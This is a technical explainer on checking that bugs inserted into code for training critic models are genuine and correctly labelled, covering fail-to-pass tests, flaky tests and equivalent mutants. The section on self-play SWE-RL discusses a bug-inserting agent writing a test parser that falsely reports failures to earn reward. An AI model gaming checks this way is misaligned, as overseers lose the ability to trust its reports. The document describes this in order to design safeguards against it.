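# Confirming that automatically inserted errors are genuine and correctly labelled

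## What the label on an inserted error claims, and how it can be false

A critic is a model trained to point out errors in work such as programs, proofs or worked answers. Some critics only classify the work as right or wrong, while others mark where it fails or describe the error. Developers use critics to help people check other models' output, and sometimes to provide feedback for training those models.

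A critic learns best from examples whose errors are already known, but such examples are scarce. Developers often make more by taking work they believe is correct, called the base, and changing it to insert an error. They store a label with each example, which records that the work is wrong and often where, in what way and how badly. A rule-based program or a language model can produce thousands of these examples, but some insertions fail. The change may do nothing, break something other than intended, or be made to a base that already contained a mistake. The label is then false, and the critic still trains on it. Developers can catch many of these failures by running tests, comparing final answers, recomputing steps, using proof checkers or asking another model to judge, but each check confirms only part of the label.

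### How CriticGPT came by its known errors

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presents CriticGPT, an OpenAI critic built on GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer and attaches written comments to quoted passages of the answer. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare several outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the critic trains to score well with the reward model.

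Comparing critiques is useful only if raters judge them well, which is hard with ordinary code. Style influences their judgment, and they may be unable to verify an obscure complaint or may not notice a serious bug that every critique missed. Many answers contain no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them provides little information. A known bug makes the comparison easier because the rater can check whether each critique mentions it.

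For OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had just caught it in code review. They asked the contractors to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They did not strictly enforce this condition, but report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The same contractor then ranked three model-written critiques alongside a fourth assembled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. According to the paper, having one person do both jobs made it easy to tell when a critique had caught the inserted bug, but contractors typically rated their own critiques more generously than independent raters did.

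Known bugs seem to have made the ratings more consistent. Two raters agreed far more often on whether a critique included the reference bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the code came from ordinary low-rated ChatGPT answers, and agreed much more when it contained an inserted bug with a description, though the two sets of code also differed in other ways. Critics trained only on critiques of untampered code did much worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs in an automated evaluation that used GPT-4 in place of human raters. The researchers suspect this was because noisier ratings produced a worse reward model.

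Checking that a critic missed the bug measures how hard the bug is to find, not whether it is real. A good critic also reports nothing when an edit is harmless, so this check alone would let harmless edits through and might even favour them. The evidence for the label came from the contractor, who had read the code, set out to break it and written down how. There was less evidence that the original code was correct, since it was a ChatGPT answer that nobody had proved correct, and the finished critic later found problems in answers that human raters had called flawless.

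### When a program or a model inserts the error

McAleese and colleagues left model-inserted bugs to future work. They had good reason to want them, because the bugs people insert differ from the mistakes language models make naturally, and a model's bugs might be closer to those mistakes. Other groups have since used models to insert bugs, so a person no longer vouches for each one.

The simplest procedure is to ask a model once for a labelled error. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 and a smaller open model from OpenAI to add exactly one new bug to a competition program and to report its type and character positions, which produced 8,808 altered programs. Their validation script checked that the results had no syntax or compilation errors. The dataset they started from supplies test cases, but the validation they describe does not run them. They acknowledge that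 this may introduce noise, particularly for repairing and locating errors. Under such a procedure, the only evidence that a program contains the bug on its label is that a model was asked to put it there.

The fact that a model was told to insert an error is poor evidence that it did. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B insert privacy bugs into Android code. They wanted to generate better tests and used no critic, but the insertion step is the same. They kept 9,095 altered classes that compiled and passed the existing tests, and 25% of these were identical to the original code. They also examined a sample of 381 by hand. In 36% of them the program behaved exactly as before, and in 24% the model had only added a comment, sometimes one announcing the bug it was supposed to insert.

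These rates probably overstate the problem for insertion in general. Foster and colleagues wanted bugs that existing tests missed, so they discarded every change that broke a test, and a change that does nothing always passes that filter. Unaltered copies also occur outside Meta, though. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) reports that models return many of them.

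### A counting function and three attempted insertions

In this example, the task is to return how many entries in a list of integers lie between two integers lo and hi, inclusive, where lo is no greater than hi. The base is this correct Python function.

```python
def count_between(xs, lo, hi):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x >= lo and x <= hi:
            total += 1
    return total
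```

Suppose a model makes three separate attempts to insert a bug, each starting from the clean base, and writes a label for each.

| Change to the base | Label the model stores | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| `x <= hi` becomes `x < hi` | Wrong: leaves out the upper endpoint | Genuine error |
| `x >= lo` becomes `not (x < lo)` | Wrong: mishandles the lower endpoint | No effect |
| Adds the comment `# BUG: no check for an empty list` | Wrong: missing check | No effect |

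Dropping the upper endpoint is a genuine error, meaning it makes the work wrong by the standard the task sets. For the list 3, 5, 8 with lo = 3 and hi = 8, the answer should be 3, but the altered function returns 2. Most inputs don't reveal the error, because the two versions agree whenever hi is not in the list.

The rewritten comparison is a no-effect change, meaning that the text differs but the work is still correct. Software engineers call such a change to a program an equivalent mutant, a term from mutation testing, the older practice of planting small faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them. "At least lo" and "not below lo" are the same condition for integers, which the task specifies. With floating-point inputs, they would differ in one case. If lo were the special value "not a number", every comparison with it would be false, so the original condition would reject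 every entry and the rewritten one would accept all those up to hi. So whether a change is harmless depends on which inputs the task allows.

The comment doesn't change what the computer executes. It also wrongly describes the function, which correctly returns 0 for an empty list and needs no check.

### Five claims in one label

The full label on the dropped-endpoint error might be "wrong, at the comparison with `hi`, a boundary error". Anyone who trains a critic on this label relies on five claims, two of them implicit.

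One implicit claim of the label is that the material was correct before the error was inserted. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a critic for translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They make their flawed examples by having a model corrupt good translations. They left out two widely used collections of translations, miniF2F and ProofNet, because earlier studies had found translations in them that do not match the original statements. They argue that errors in the starting material could spread unpredictably through the synthetic examples.

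Most checks test the label's claim that the altered version is wrong. The claims about where the error is and what kind it is presuppose this, but confirming that the version is wrong gives them little support. An error may not even have a single correct location. The dropped endpoint is in one comparison, but a missing check has no particular location. OpenAI says that its work on CriticGPT covered errors that can be pointed out in one place, although real mistakes can be spread over many parts of an answer.

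Labelling an error by kind requires a list of kinds and a rule for choosing among them. In the scheme that Granger and colleagues used, which separates logic errors from loop errors, the dropped endpoint could count as either, because it is a faulty condition inside a loop. Wang and colleagues set priorities among their 28 categories for such cases, so that a specific type of error takes precedence over a category that only identifies the affected part of the statement. They then had a model classify every example again. Of 56,673 altered statements that compiled, 52,521 received a stable, unambiguous category. The other 7% or so may still have contained real errors, but they had no dependable label.

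The last claim, again usually unstated, is that nothing else is wrong. It holds if the base was correct and the insertion made a single change with a single consequence. Labels that include a corrected version, like those of Wang and colleagues, depend directly on this claim, because the correction is right only if it contains no other error.

### How each claim fails, and what the critic learns

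If a change has no effect on what the code does, labelling it as an error can lead a rater or an automatic scorer to prefer the wrong critique. Suppose one critique of the rewritten comparison objects to the line with the lower endpoint, while another correctly says that the function is fine. The first is preferred because it matches the label. Repeated often enough, this trains a critic to complain about unusual but correct code. Critics were already prone to inventing bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that invented bugs and nitpicks were much more common in model-written critiques than in human ones. The comment-only insertion instead trains a critic to repeat the comment without examining the code, since that can be enough to match the label.

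A label can give the wrong place or description for an error that is real. If the model dropped the upper endpoint but recorded a fault at the lower one, a critic that found the true fault would score worse than one that repeated the false account. The verdict that the work contains an error would still be right, so a check on the verdict alone would pass the example.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when an insertion consists of many edits. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, have an agent plant bugs throughout a machine-learning codebase. They accept the result if the program crashes or if its performance score falls by more than three standard deviations of the clean version's variation between runs (by at least 10% where they have not measured that variation). One potent bug can be enough to pass this test even if several other edits are harmless. Wu and colleagues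 therefore undo edits until performance recovers, then apply each edit alone to the clean code and measure its effect. They record inert edits as decoys, which the grading ignores. Without that step, the label on the whole codebase would be correct, but some of the individual bug records would be false.

An unlisted error is a real error that the label does not record. It may have been in the base already, or the insertion may have introduced it. To study how human and model bugs interact, Granger and colleagues deliberately started 6,086 of their altered programs from code that already had a human bug. They know about those bugs, so their labels can allow for them. But if a developer mistakes such code for clean, a critic that reports the old bug is marked down for a false alarm. To avoid introducing unlisted errors during insertion, *CECOR* (2026), which describes a way of building false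 factual claims out of true ones, recommends corrupting one reasoning step at a time, because several corrupted steps can interact and produce unplanned inconsistencies.

How much harm an unlisted error does depends on how critiques are scored. CriticGPT's raters also judged whether a critique missed anything serious, so a critique could earn credit for a real bug outside the label, which it could not under a scheme that counts only matches with the label. Even with the broader ratings, McAleese and colleagues found that the critic learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Those labels were unbalanced rather than false, but the result suggests that a critic also learns to leave out the kinds of error missing from its labels.

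The verdict can also be false when the change does alter the function's behavior. Suppose a model makes the counting function swap lo and hi whenever lo is larger. The new function differs from the base only on inputs that the task rules out, so neither version is wrong. A procedure that treats every difference from the base as an error would mark the new function as flawed, and the critic would learn to enforce a requirement that isn't in the task.

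A flawed example can also be marked correct, for two main reasons. Training sets usually include some clean work so that the critic learns when not to object, and a base with an undetected error is included as clean. The check on an inserted error can also miss it. Someone who tests the dropped endpoint only on lists that do not contain `hi` will see no difference, conclude that the change did nothing, and perhaps file the function among the correct examples. The critic is then trained to overlook the kind of bug it was supposed to find.

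## Confirming inserted bugs by running tests

Running the program is the most direct way to find out whether an inserted bug is genuine. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the outcome with an expected one. If the original program passes and the altered version fails, the developer has a witness, which is a concrete input that exposes the error and a way to run it. The label then depends on the test rather than on the output of the model that made the change, so the procedure has to guard against wrong tests, tests whose results vary between runs, and changes that merely stop the program from starting.

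### A fail-to-pass test for the counting function

Developers can confirm an inserted bug in five steps.

1. Run all the tests on the base and set aside any that fail.
2. Repeat the run a few times and set aside any test whose result changes.
3. Apply the change to a clean copy and check that the program still compiles or loads.
4. Run the remaining tests on the altered copy, and keep the example only if at least one fails.
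5. Undo the change and run the failing tests again. They should now pass.

A test that remains after all five steps is a fail-to-pass test. The name comes from program repair, where the same test fails before the fix and passes after it.

Suppose the counting function has four tests, all with lo = 3 and hi = 8, and the inserted bug changes `x <= hi` to `x < hi`.

| List | Expected | Base | Altered version | After undoing the change |
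|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 5, 8 | 3 | 3 | **2** | 3 |

Only the last list contains an element equal to hi, so only the fourth test catches the dropped endpoint. The first test alone runs every line of the function, so a line-coverage tool would report full coverage without the fourth. With only the first three tests, the bug would look like a change with no effect, and telling the two apart would take other methods.

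Running the tests on the base guards against labelling errors caused by wrong tests. Python's `range` leaves out its upper end, so a test writer might easily assume that the counting function does too, and expect 2 for the list 3, 5, 8. The correct base returns 3 and fails this test, while the buggy version returns 2 and passes. Anyone who tested only the buggy version would label it as correct code.

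A test failure on the base can also mean that the base is wrong. If people wrote the tests carefully, it makes more sense to suspect the base than the test, because a faulty base leaves an unlisted error in every example made from it.

The compile check matters because a program that does not load fails every test. If the model deletes the colon after `for x in xs`, Python rejects the file and all four tests fail. The program is broken, but a label describing a boundary error would be false, and a critic learns little from a mistake that the interpreter already reports.

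Undoing the change and rerunning the tests catches failures with other causes, such as a stale build or a file left behind by an earlier run. Starting again from a clean copy is safer than editing the altered one back by hand.

### Tests that fail at random

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, because its result depends on timing, a network connection, random numbers or test order. It can make a harmless change look like a bug. If a test fails in one run out of ten regardless of the code, and the runs are independent, the chance that it passes on the base, fails on the altered version and passes again once the change is undone is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 8%. If a suite contains ten such tests, a harmless change has about a 57% chance of producing this pattern in at least one of them.

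Repeating the runs reduces the risk quickly. If a developer runs each stage three times and accepts a test only when all the results fit the expected pattern, the chance per test falls to 0.9⁶ × 0.1³, or about 0.05%, and the chance for the ten together to about 0.5%. Repeating the runs on the altered and restored versions takes little extra time, because only the tests that failed need repeating.

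Real failures are often not independent, though. If an outside service goes down for an hour, three runs in that hour will all fail. Alternating runs of the clean and altered versions helps because an outage then affects both.

*WITNESSGYM* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bugs planted in Java projects, avoids much of the problem by leaving out tests that depend on external services, network access or nondeterministic timing. It also leaves out bugs whose effects are hard to observe reliably, such as those that only slow a program down. This keeps the labels reliable but excludes some genuine bugs. For instance, a fault that appears only when two threads happen to interfere with each other would rarely make a test fail three times in a row.

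### How many attempted bugs break a test

The largest set of figures on this filter comes from software repair. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) put bugs into 128 Python projects to create about 50,000 tasks for training agents to fix bugs. They confirmed the bugs as a critic's developer would. They applied each candidate change to the project, ran its test suite, and kept the change only if it broke at least one test that had passed before. They also discarded any candidate that made the tests run longer than two minutes, which probably removed some genuine bugs that cause endless loops or severe slowdowns.

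They tried several ways of making candidates, and the share that broke a test varied widely.

| How the candidate was made | Share that broke a test | Examples kept | Median number of tests broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model edits a function to insert a bug | 56.0% | 17,887 | 4 |
| A model rewrites a function from its header and description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 4 |
| Rules edit the code, for example by changing an operator | 40.2% | 15,641 | 7 |
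| A model undoes a past change to the project | 33.8% | 2,344 | 3 |
| Several candidates combined | 96.9% | 10,092 | 15 |

Overall, half of the candidates failed the filter. Yang and colleagues explain that either the project's tests did not cover the change or the change introduced no real problem. The test run looks the same in both cases, so the 56.0% is the share of requested bugs that the tests confirmed, and the share that were genuine is probably higher.

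The 35.0% for rewrites should be read differently because Yang and colleagues asked the model to write a function's body from its header and description, rather than asking it for bugs. The resulting bugs are natural mistakes, which makes them attractive for training a critic. However, a description often leaves out details that the rest of the project relies on, so a rewritten function may do everything its description requires and still break a test. This is a real bug for the project, but a critic that sees only the function and its description would lack the information needed to identify it.

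The high figure for combinations doesn't show that every part is a genuine bug, because one potent part is usually enough to break a test. A developer who labels each part needs to test the parts separately, as Wu and colleagues did with their machine-learning codebases.

Yang and colleagues check that more than 80% of a project's existing tests pass before they use it. Not requiring every test to pass is reasonable in a large project where some fail because of a missing library. They count only tests that passed before a bug was inserted, so an earlier failure cannot confirm the bug. That failure may still point to an unlisted error, but this matters less for a repair agent, which only has to fix what the task describes, than for a critic.

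The failing test also helps in writing the label. Yang and colleagues have a model describe each bug from the code change, the source of one randomly chosen fail-to-pass test and the output of the failing run. The model can therefore describe an observed failure, but if a bug breaks many tests, the chosen one may not show all of its consequences.

### When the model inserting the bug also supplies the tests

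Yang and colleagues use a test suite they already have running. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, assume much less. They use reinforcement learning to train one model both to insert bugs into a project and to repair them. The bug-inserting agent gets a project with its dependencies installed and must work out how to run the tests.

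The agent hands over five things: the change that creates the bug, a script that runs the tests, a list of the test files involved, a program (the parser) that turns the raw output into a pass or fail for each test, and a second change that removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. With the second change applied, the visible tests miss the bug, just as a project's existing tests miss a real one. The repairing agent is shown the reverse of this change, which restores the tests, as a description of what the program should do.

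An agent that supplies its own evidence has obvious opportunities to supply bad evidence, and the training gives it a reason to. Wei and colleagues therefore check the test equipment as well as the bug:

- Every listed test file must already exist in the original project, and the list must include every file that the weakening touches. The agent can choose among the project's tests, but it cannot confirm its bug with a new test file designed to fail.
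- The parser must reliably convert the test output into a result for each test.
- On the original project, the script must produce a list of passing tests, and the number of tests must exceed a set minimum.
- The inserted change must alter at least a minimum number of files.
- At least a minimum number of tests that pass on the original must fail once the bug is in place.
- Some of the tests that fail on the buggy version must pass again after the weakening, which confirms that the weakening hides the failure.

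A further check reverts the changed files one at a time to help determine whether every part of the change belongs in the label. Wei and colleagues also tell the agent to repair any incompatibilities its change causes, so that the project still runs and the bug is more than a syntax error.

If any check fails, the inserting agent receives a reward of −1. If the bug passes, the reward depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed. It is −0.8 when s is 0 or 1, and 1 − 1.8s in between. The reward is 0.55 for a bug that one attempt in four repairs, and −0.35 for one that three in four repair. The highest rewards therefore go to bugs that are repaired only rarely. The penalty at s = 0 also matters for the labels, because a bug that no attempt repairs may be an impossible task, for example one whose tests demand behavior that nobody could infer.

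The script and parser remain the weak point because the agent writes both. A parser that falsely reported failures for the altered version could in principle satisfy the rule about failing tests. If the design were used for a critic, no repair attempt would expose the false failures, so it would be better for whoever adopts it to supply the script and parser themselves.

### Putting bugs where a test will reach them

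Running tests to filter bugs after inserting them wastes effort on every change to code that no test runs. Qi and colleagues avoid this by choosing the test first. They add logging to the start of each function in a project, run the tests one by one and record which functions each test reaches. Once they have chosen a test, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 inserts a bug of a specified type into one of the functions that the test reaches. The test already supplies the input and the expected result.

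A test can run the buggy code without exposing the bug, as the first three tests of the counting function show. So Qi and colleagues rebuild the project and rerun the chosen test after each attempt. If the test does not reveal the bug, they give the output to the agent and ask it to try again. The agent gets up to three attempts, each from a clean copy.

They accept a candidate only if it passes three checks in turn. First, the edit must change the production code, which rules out empty edits, reformatting and edits to the tests or build files. Second, the edit must look structurally like the requested type of bug. For example, a request for a fault in how two objects are compared should not produce a null-pointer error. Finally, the test must pass on the clean project and expose the bug in the altered one. A compilation failure or an unrelated breakdown in the test environment does not count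 as exposing the bug.

About 63% of the attempted candidates passed the whole process, which produced 1,300 cases from six projects at a cost of roughly $16,500. That rate is not comparable with the 56.0% in *SWE-smith*, because Qi and colleagues allowed retries and aimed at code that a test already reached. Their process later rewrites the code around each bug by adding helper functions or moving values through extra steps. After each rewrite, they rerun the same test and undo the rewrite if the test no longer exposes the bug.

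They store the test with each case as its witness, and remove the test's contents before asking an agent to demonstrate the bug. The witness is worth keeping because storing it takes little effort and finding one again can be difficult. They told several coding agents the type and location of each bug in a sample of 900 and asked for a working demonstration. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded in 68.9% of cases on average. Without the stored witnesses, a developer who relied on such an agent to recheck the labels would have had reason to doubt nearly a third of these confirmed bugs.

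The method is biased because every bug it confirms makes an existing test fail. A critic trained only on such bugs would have few examples of the kind that real projects ship with, which by definition got past the tests. Qi and colleagues restrict some bugs to rare inputs during the rewriting stage, but those bugs must still make the stored test fail.

### Comparing a mutant with its reference

For short, self-contained functions, the filter can be simple. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, start from MBPP, a collection of 974 small Python problems with reference solutions. They make mutants by changing a reference solution in one place, for example swapping a comparison, shifting a constant by one or dropping a condition. They keep a mutant only if the reference passes every hidden test and the mutant fails at least one. This left 7,358 bugs from 726 problems.

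They use these programs to train a model to classify each one as correct or buggy. If the model answers "buggy", it must also give a counterexample, a single call to the function with the arguments written out. A checker runs the call on both the reference and the program being classified. It accepts the counterexample if the reference runs without error and the other program returns something different, raises an exception or takes too long. For the dropped endpoint, `count_between([8], 3, 8)` works because the reference returns 1 and the altered version returns 0. Both return 1 for `count_between([5], 3, 8)`, so the checker rejects that call even though the program is buggy.

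A critic trained this way must produce its own counterexample, so it cannot earn a reward by guessing that a program has a bug. A valid counterexample earns r, and a failed one earns nothing. A verdict of "correct" earns 0.3 on any program, including a buggy one. Bottman and Oblomkov could have run the hidden tests to catch false "correct" verdicts, but chose not to, so that each buggy program stands in for one whose bug the available tests miss.

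The size of r then determines what the model learns. If the checker accepts a share p of the model's counterexamples, reporting a bug in a buggy program earns p × r on average, while calling it correct always earns 0.3. One small coding model started with p = 0.735. With r = 0.204, reporting a bug earned half as much as calling the program correct, and within 20 training steps the model had stopped reporting bugs in any of the buggy test programs. With r = 0.817, reporting a bug earned twice as much, and after 100 steps the model caught 74% of the buggy programs and accepted 79% of the correct ones. When reporting a bug earned three times as much, the model caught 93% of the buggy programs but accepted only 45% of the correct ones. These are single runs of a small model, so the exact percentages mean little, but too large a reward for finding bugs clearly can bring back the false alarms that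 careful labels were supposed to prevent.

Comparing against a reference can also confirm bugs wrongly, because the checker accepts any input on which the reference runs without error, even if the task doesn't allow that input. For example, one altered version of the counting function swaps lo and hi when lo is larger. On `count_between([5], 8, 3)`, the reference returns 0 and the altered function returns 1, so the checker would accept the call as proof of a bug, although the task rules out such inputs. This did no harm in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, where every correct program was a copy of the reference. A dataset with correct programs written in other ways would need an extra check that the input is allowed.

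### Wrong tests and thin suites

All of these filters are only as reliable as their tests. Many bases come with no tests, particularly when a model wrote both the problem and the solution, and developers then ask a model to write the tests too.

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, examined model-written tests, which they used to select solutions for training a model to write code, keeping those that passed. For a human check, they took 300 Python samples, 200 that had passed the simplest kind of generated test and 100 that had failed. Junior programming experts judged the tests and wrote more of their own, and two senior experts reviewed and extended those.

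The experts judged 21% of the generated tests both correct and complete. Another 53.6% were correct but incomplete, and roughly a quarter were wrong. Of the samples that failed the generated tests, 49% passed the junior experts' tests. Gureja and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of verdicts agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.07 between the generated tests and the experts' tests, compared with 0.77 between the junior and senior experts' tests.

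If a developer treated every program that fails a generated test as buggy, up to about half of those labels might therefore be false. That estimate is high because a program can pass the junior experts' tests and still be wrong. Agreement was only 0.09 even among samples whose generated tests the experts had judged correct, so wrong tests cannot account for all of the disagreement. The rejected group also had only 100 samples. But even a much lower rate of false labels would be a serious problem for a critic.

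The fail-to-pass procedure removes much of this danger, since a test that fails on a correct base is never used on the altered version. Two kinds of wrong test still get through. The first kind requires more than the task does. For example, a test that expects 0 when lo is greater than hi passes on the original counting function and fails on the version that swaps the two, so a harmless change is labelled as a bug. The second kind takes its expected answers from the base's own output, which is a common shortcut for producing tests in bulk. If the base has an error, the test expects the wrong answer, and a change that happens to repair the error will fail and enter the dataset labelled as a bug. Running the tests on the base cannot reveal this, because the base passes tests built from its own output.

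More than half of the generated tests in this study were correct but incomplete. A filter that relied on them would discard genuine bugs that the tests miss, such as the dropped endpoint.

Adding tests helped only up to a point. When Gureja and colleagues required solutions to pass two generated tests instead of one, the model trained on the results solved about 3 percentage points more problems on its first attempt. Requiring more than two lowered performance, and they found that the stricter filters had disproportionately removed hard problems. Improving the tests helped more reliably. Showing the test-writing model a candidate solution and asking it to target edge cases raised performance by about 3 points over the simplest prompt, and asking for tests that at least one of several candidate solutions would fail added another point.

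These results concern models that write code, and the same gains may not hold for critics. But the loss of hard problems probably carries over. Each extra generated test may be wrong, in which case a correct base can fail it, and a model is more likely to write a wrong test for a hard problem. If the developer drops every base that fails a test, the critic ends up training on easy code. With generated tests, it may be better to drop the test and keep the base if there is independent reason to believe the base is right.

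### Inserted bugs in chip designs

Hardware engineers face the same problem with much slower tests. They describe a chip's logic in a specialized programming language and simulate it to see whether it behaves as intended. *BugGen* (Jasper, Luu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to insert bugs into five blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, with two changes per example. The system compiles the altered design, runs OpenTitan's own test suite with varied random seeds, and accepts the example if at least one test fails. If the example does not compile or breaks no test, the system undoes the changes and tries again.

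On the first attempt, 56.4% of the examples were valid, and 94.2% were within two retries. Of 1,000 individual changes made on first attempts, 538 were detected by the tests, 358 did not compile, and 104 compiled but broke no test. The paper treats these 104 as bugs that OpenTitan's tests missed, but without a failing test, some of them may be harmless. One block, which handles encryption, accounted for 72 of the 104, and two of the other blocks had none.

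Retrying produces more accepted examples, but it also affects which bugs end up in the dataset. Jasper and colleagues show the model its past results and tell it to avoid regions that keep producing undetectable bugs, so the accepted examples lean toward parts of the design that the tests already check closely. Also, because one failing test marks both changes in an example as successful, a harmless change can be recorded alongside a genuine bug.

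*BugGen 2.0* (Luu, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter rule for its initial examples, each of which must break at least two tests. This gives some protection against a single flaky or wrong test, but it also discards subtle bugs. For example, it would reject the dropped endpoint in the counting function, which fails only one of the four tests. In one run on the encryption block, 140 examples met the rule, 40 failed the syntax or compile checks, and 23 compiled but broke too few tests.

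Simulation takes a lot of computation, so Luu and colleagues then simulate only some variants of the accepted bugs. They generate these variants by making different changes at the same lines, and accept a simulated variant if it breaks at least one test. For the others, they estimate the chance of acceptance from how often each type of change was accepted in simulation. This let them skip 63.6% of the variant simulations for the encryption block and 33.9% for a processor core called FabScalar.

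When Luu and colleagues simulated all the variants as a check, a failing test confirmed 77.7% of those for the encryption block and 95.2% of those for the processor. On the processor variants where they could compare estimated and simulated results directly, the estimate was off by only 1.09%. An accurate estimate for the batch helps with planning but does not identify which variants are genuine. A developer who labelled every encryption block variant as a bug with a failing test would be wrong about more than one in five. They report the simulated and estimated results separately, so anyone training a critic on these variants can keep the ones that a test confirmed.

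## Separating bugs the tests miss from changes that do nothing

Without the counting function's fourth test, the version that drops the upper endpoint and the version that rewrites `x >= lo` as `not (x < lo)` both pass. The first miscounts every list that contains `hi`, while the second miscounts nothing, so labelling both as bugs or both as correct would make one label false. Discarding both avoids false labels but loses the subtle bugs that are most worth training on.

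Published estimates of how often a change does nothing differ. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) cite a range of 4% to 39%, while in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) treat the share as negligible once they have removed exact duplicates. The share must be higher among programs that pass every test, because the tests remove only genuine bugs. Suppose 5 changes in 100 do nothing and the tests catch 90% of the other 95. About 10 genuine bugs then survive with the 5 harmless changes, so about a third of the survivors do nothing. The 36% that Foster and colleagues found at Meta is also a share of the changes that passed the tests.

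### Why no procedure settles every case

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same result on every input the task allows. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. To see why, suppose we alter the counting function so that it first runs some other program, Q, for as many steps as the list has entries, and adds one to the total if Q has finished by then. If Q finishes after 5,000 steps, the altered function miscounts every list of 5,000 or more entries. If Q never finishes, the change has no effect. A procedure that always detected changes with no effect could therefore determine, for any program, whether it ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

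The problem has been known since the early days of mutation testing. Budd's thesis (1980) gives an example where equivalence is undecidable if the conditions in the program interact. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that no algorithm can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs and always finish.

People can still settle individual cases, and many are easy. One allowed input on which the versions disagree proves that the change has an effect. Proving that it has no effect requires either checking that the versions agree on every allowed input or giving an argument that covers all of them.

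The developer has to judge equivalence against what the task requires. *Bounded Loops* (2026) explains that if every change that passes the tests counts as harmless, then by definition a test suite never accepts a bug, however poor the suite is.

### Four checks, cheapest first

The fastest check compares the two versions without their comments and formatting. In Python, a developer can parse both versions into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, and compare the trees. Parsing discards comments and formatting, so the counting function with the added `# BUG` comment has the same tree as its base. Docstrings, the descriptions at the top of a function, remain in the tree and need separate treatment.

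A compiler can show that some of the remaining changes do nothing, because two versions that compile to the same machine code behave the same way. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) reports that this method, called Trivial Compiler Equivalence, can identify 30% of equivalent mutants. In C, an optimising compiler would normally produce the same instructions for `!(x < lo)` and `x >= lo` if the variables are integers. Python's compiler doesn't have type information, so it compiles the two conditions differently. Different compiled code isn't evidence of a bug, so the rewritten comparison goes on to the next check.

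The third check runs both versions on many generated inputs, and its chance of exposing a bug depends on how the developer generates them. Suppose each list has ten random integers from 0 to 99, and hi comes from the same range. About 9.6% of the lists will contain hi, so 100 inputs are almost certain to expose the dropped endpoint. If the integers and hi come from the full 32-bit range instead, only about two lists in a billion will contain hi, and a million inputs have about a 0.2% chance of exposing the bug. Good generators therefore use small ranges and copy values from one argument into another.

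For a function this simple, the developer can also try every small input. There are 210 inputs with at most two list entries, all numbers between 0 and 3, and lo no greater than hi. Dropping the endpoint gives a wrong count on 80 of them, and rewriting the comparison never does. That result only suggests that the rewritten comparison changes nothing, but the two conditions are equivalent for integers, which proves it.

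*A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) uses a similar order. A quick numerical comparison rules out equivalence for altered programs whose results differ, and a slower check examines the rest. An altered program counts as equivalent only if it passes both, so most mistakes label a harmless change as a fault. The paper treats this bias as acceptable in a score for tests, but the bias is unsuitable for critic labels. A developer labelling bugs should require an input on which the original and altered programs give different results.

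The last check is to ask a model for an input that makes the original and changed versions behave differently, then run both versions on it. The model can be wrong about the code without making the label wrong, because the label depends on the result of the run. The developer still has to confirm that the task allows the input.

### When the search finds nothing

Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, tested how well a model can do this search. They gave GPT-4o mini 7,380 altered versions of code from ten Python projects. In their scientific debugging method, the model first predicts a specific input on which the original and altered versions will behave differently, and writes an experiment to test the prediction. The system runs the experiment on both versions and returns the results. The model then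 draws a conclusion and either tries another input or writes a test, which must pass on the original and fail on the altered version. The model has ten rounds to produce such a test.

The model could label a change equivalent at any point, but Straubinger and colleagues told it to keep looking for a test so that they could check the label. They also ran a simpler loop that prompted the model for a test, returned the result and prompted it again. This loop had about the same success rate, nearly 60%, and the model labelled changes equivalent far less often.

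Most of the changes flagged as equivalent, meaning that they do nothing, did affect the program's behaviour. At least one method flagged each of 2,427 changes, but tests aimed at those changes caught 1,086 of them. The researchers then ran every generated test against every altered version and caught another 599 with tests the model had written for other changes. They examined 122 of the remaining 742 by hand and found that simple tests could catch 98. They estimate that only about 146 of the 2,427 flagged changes, or 6%, really did nothing.

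GPT-4o mini is a small model, and a stronger one would presumably find more of the differences, but a failed search would still be weak evidence that a change is harmless. Given the 599 late catches, anyone who makes many altered versions of one base could probably catch more bugs with little extra work by running every distinguishing input found for one version against all the others.

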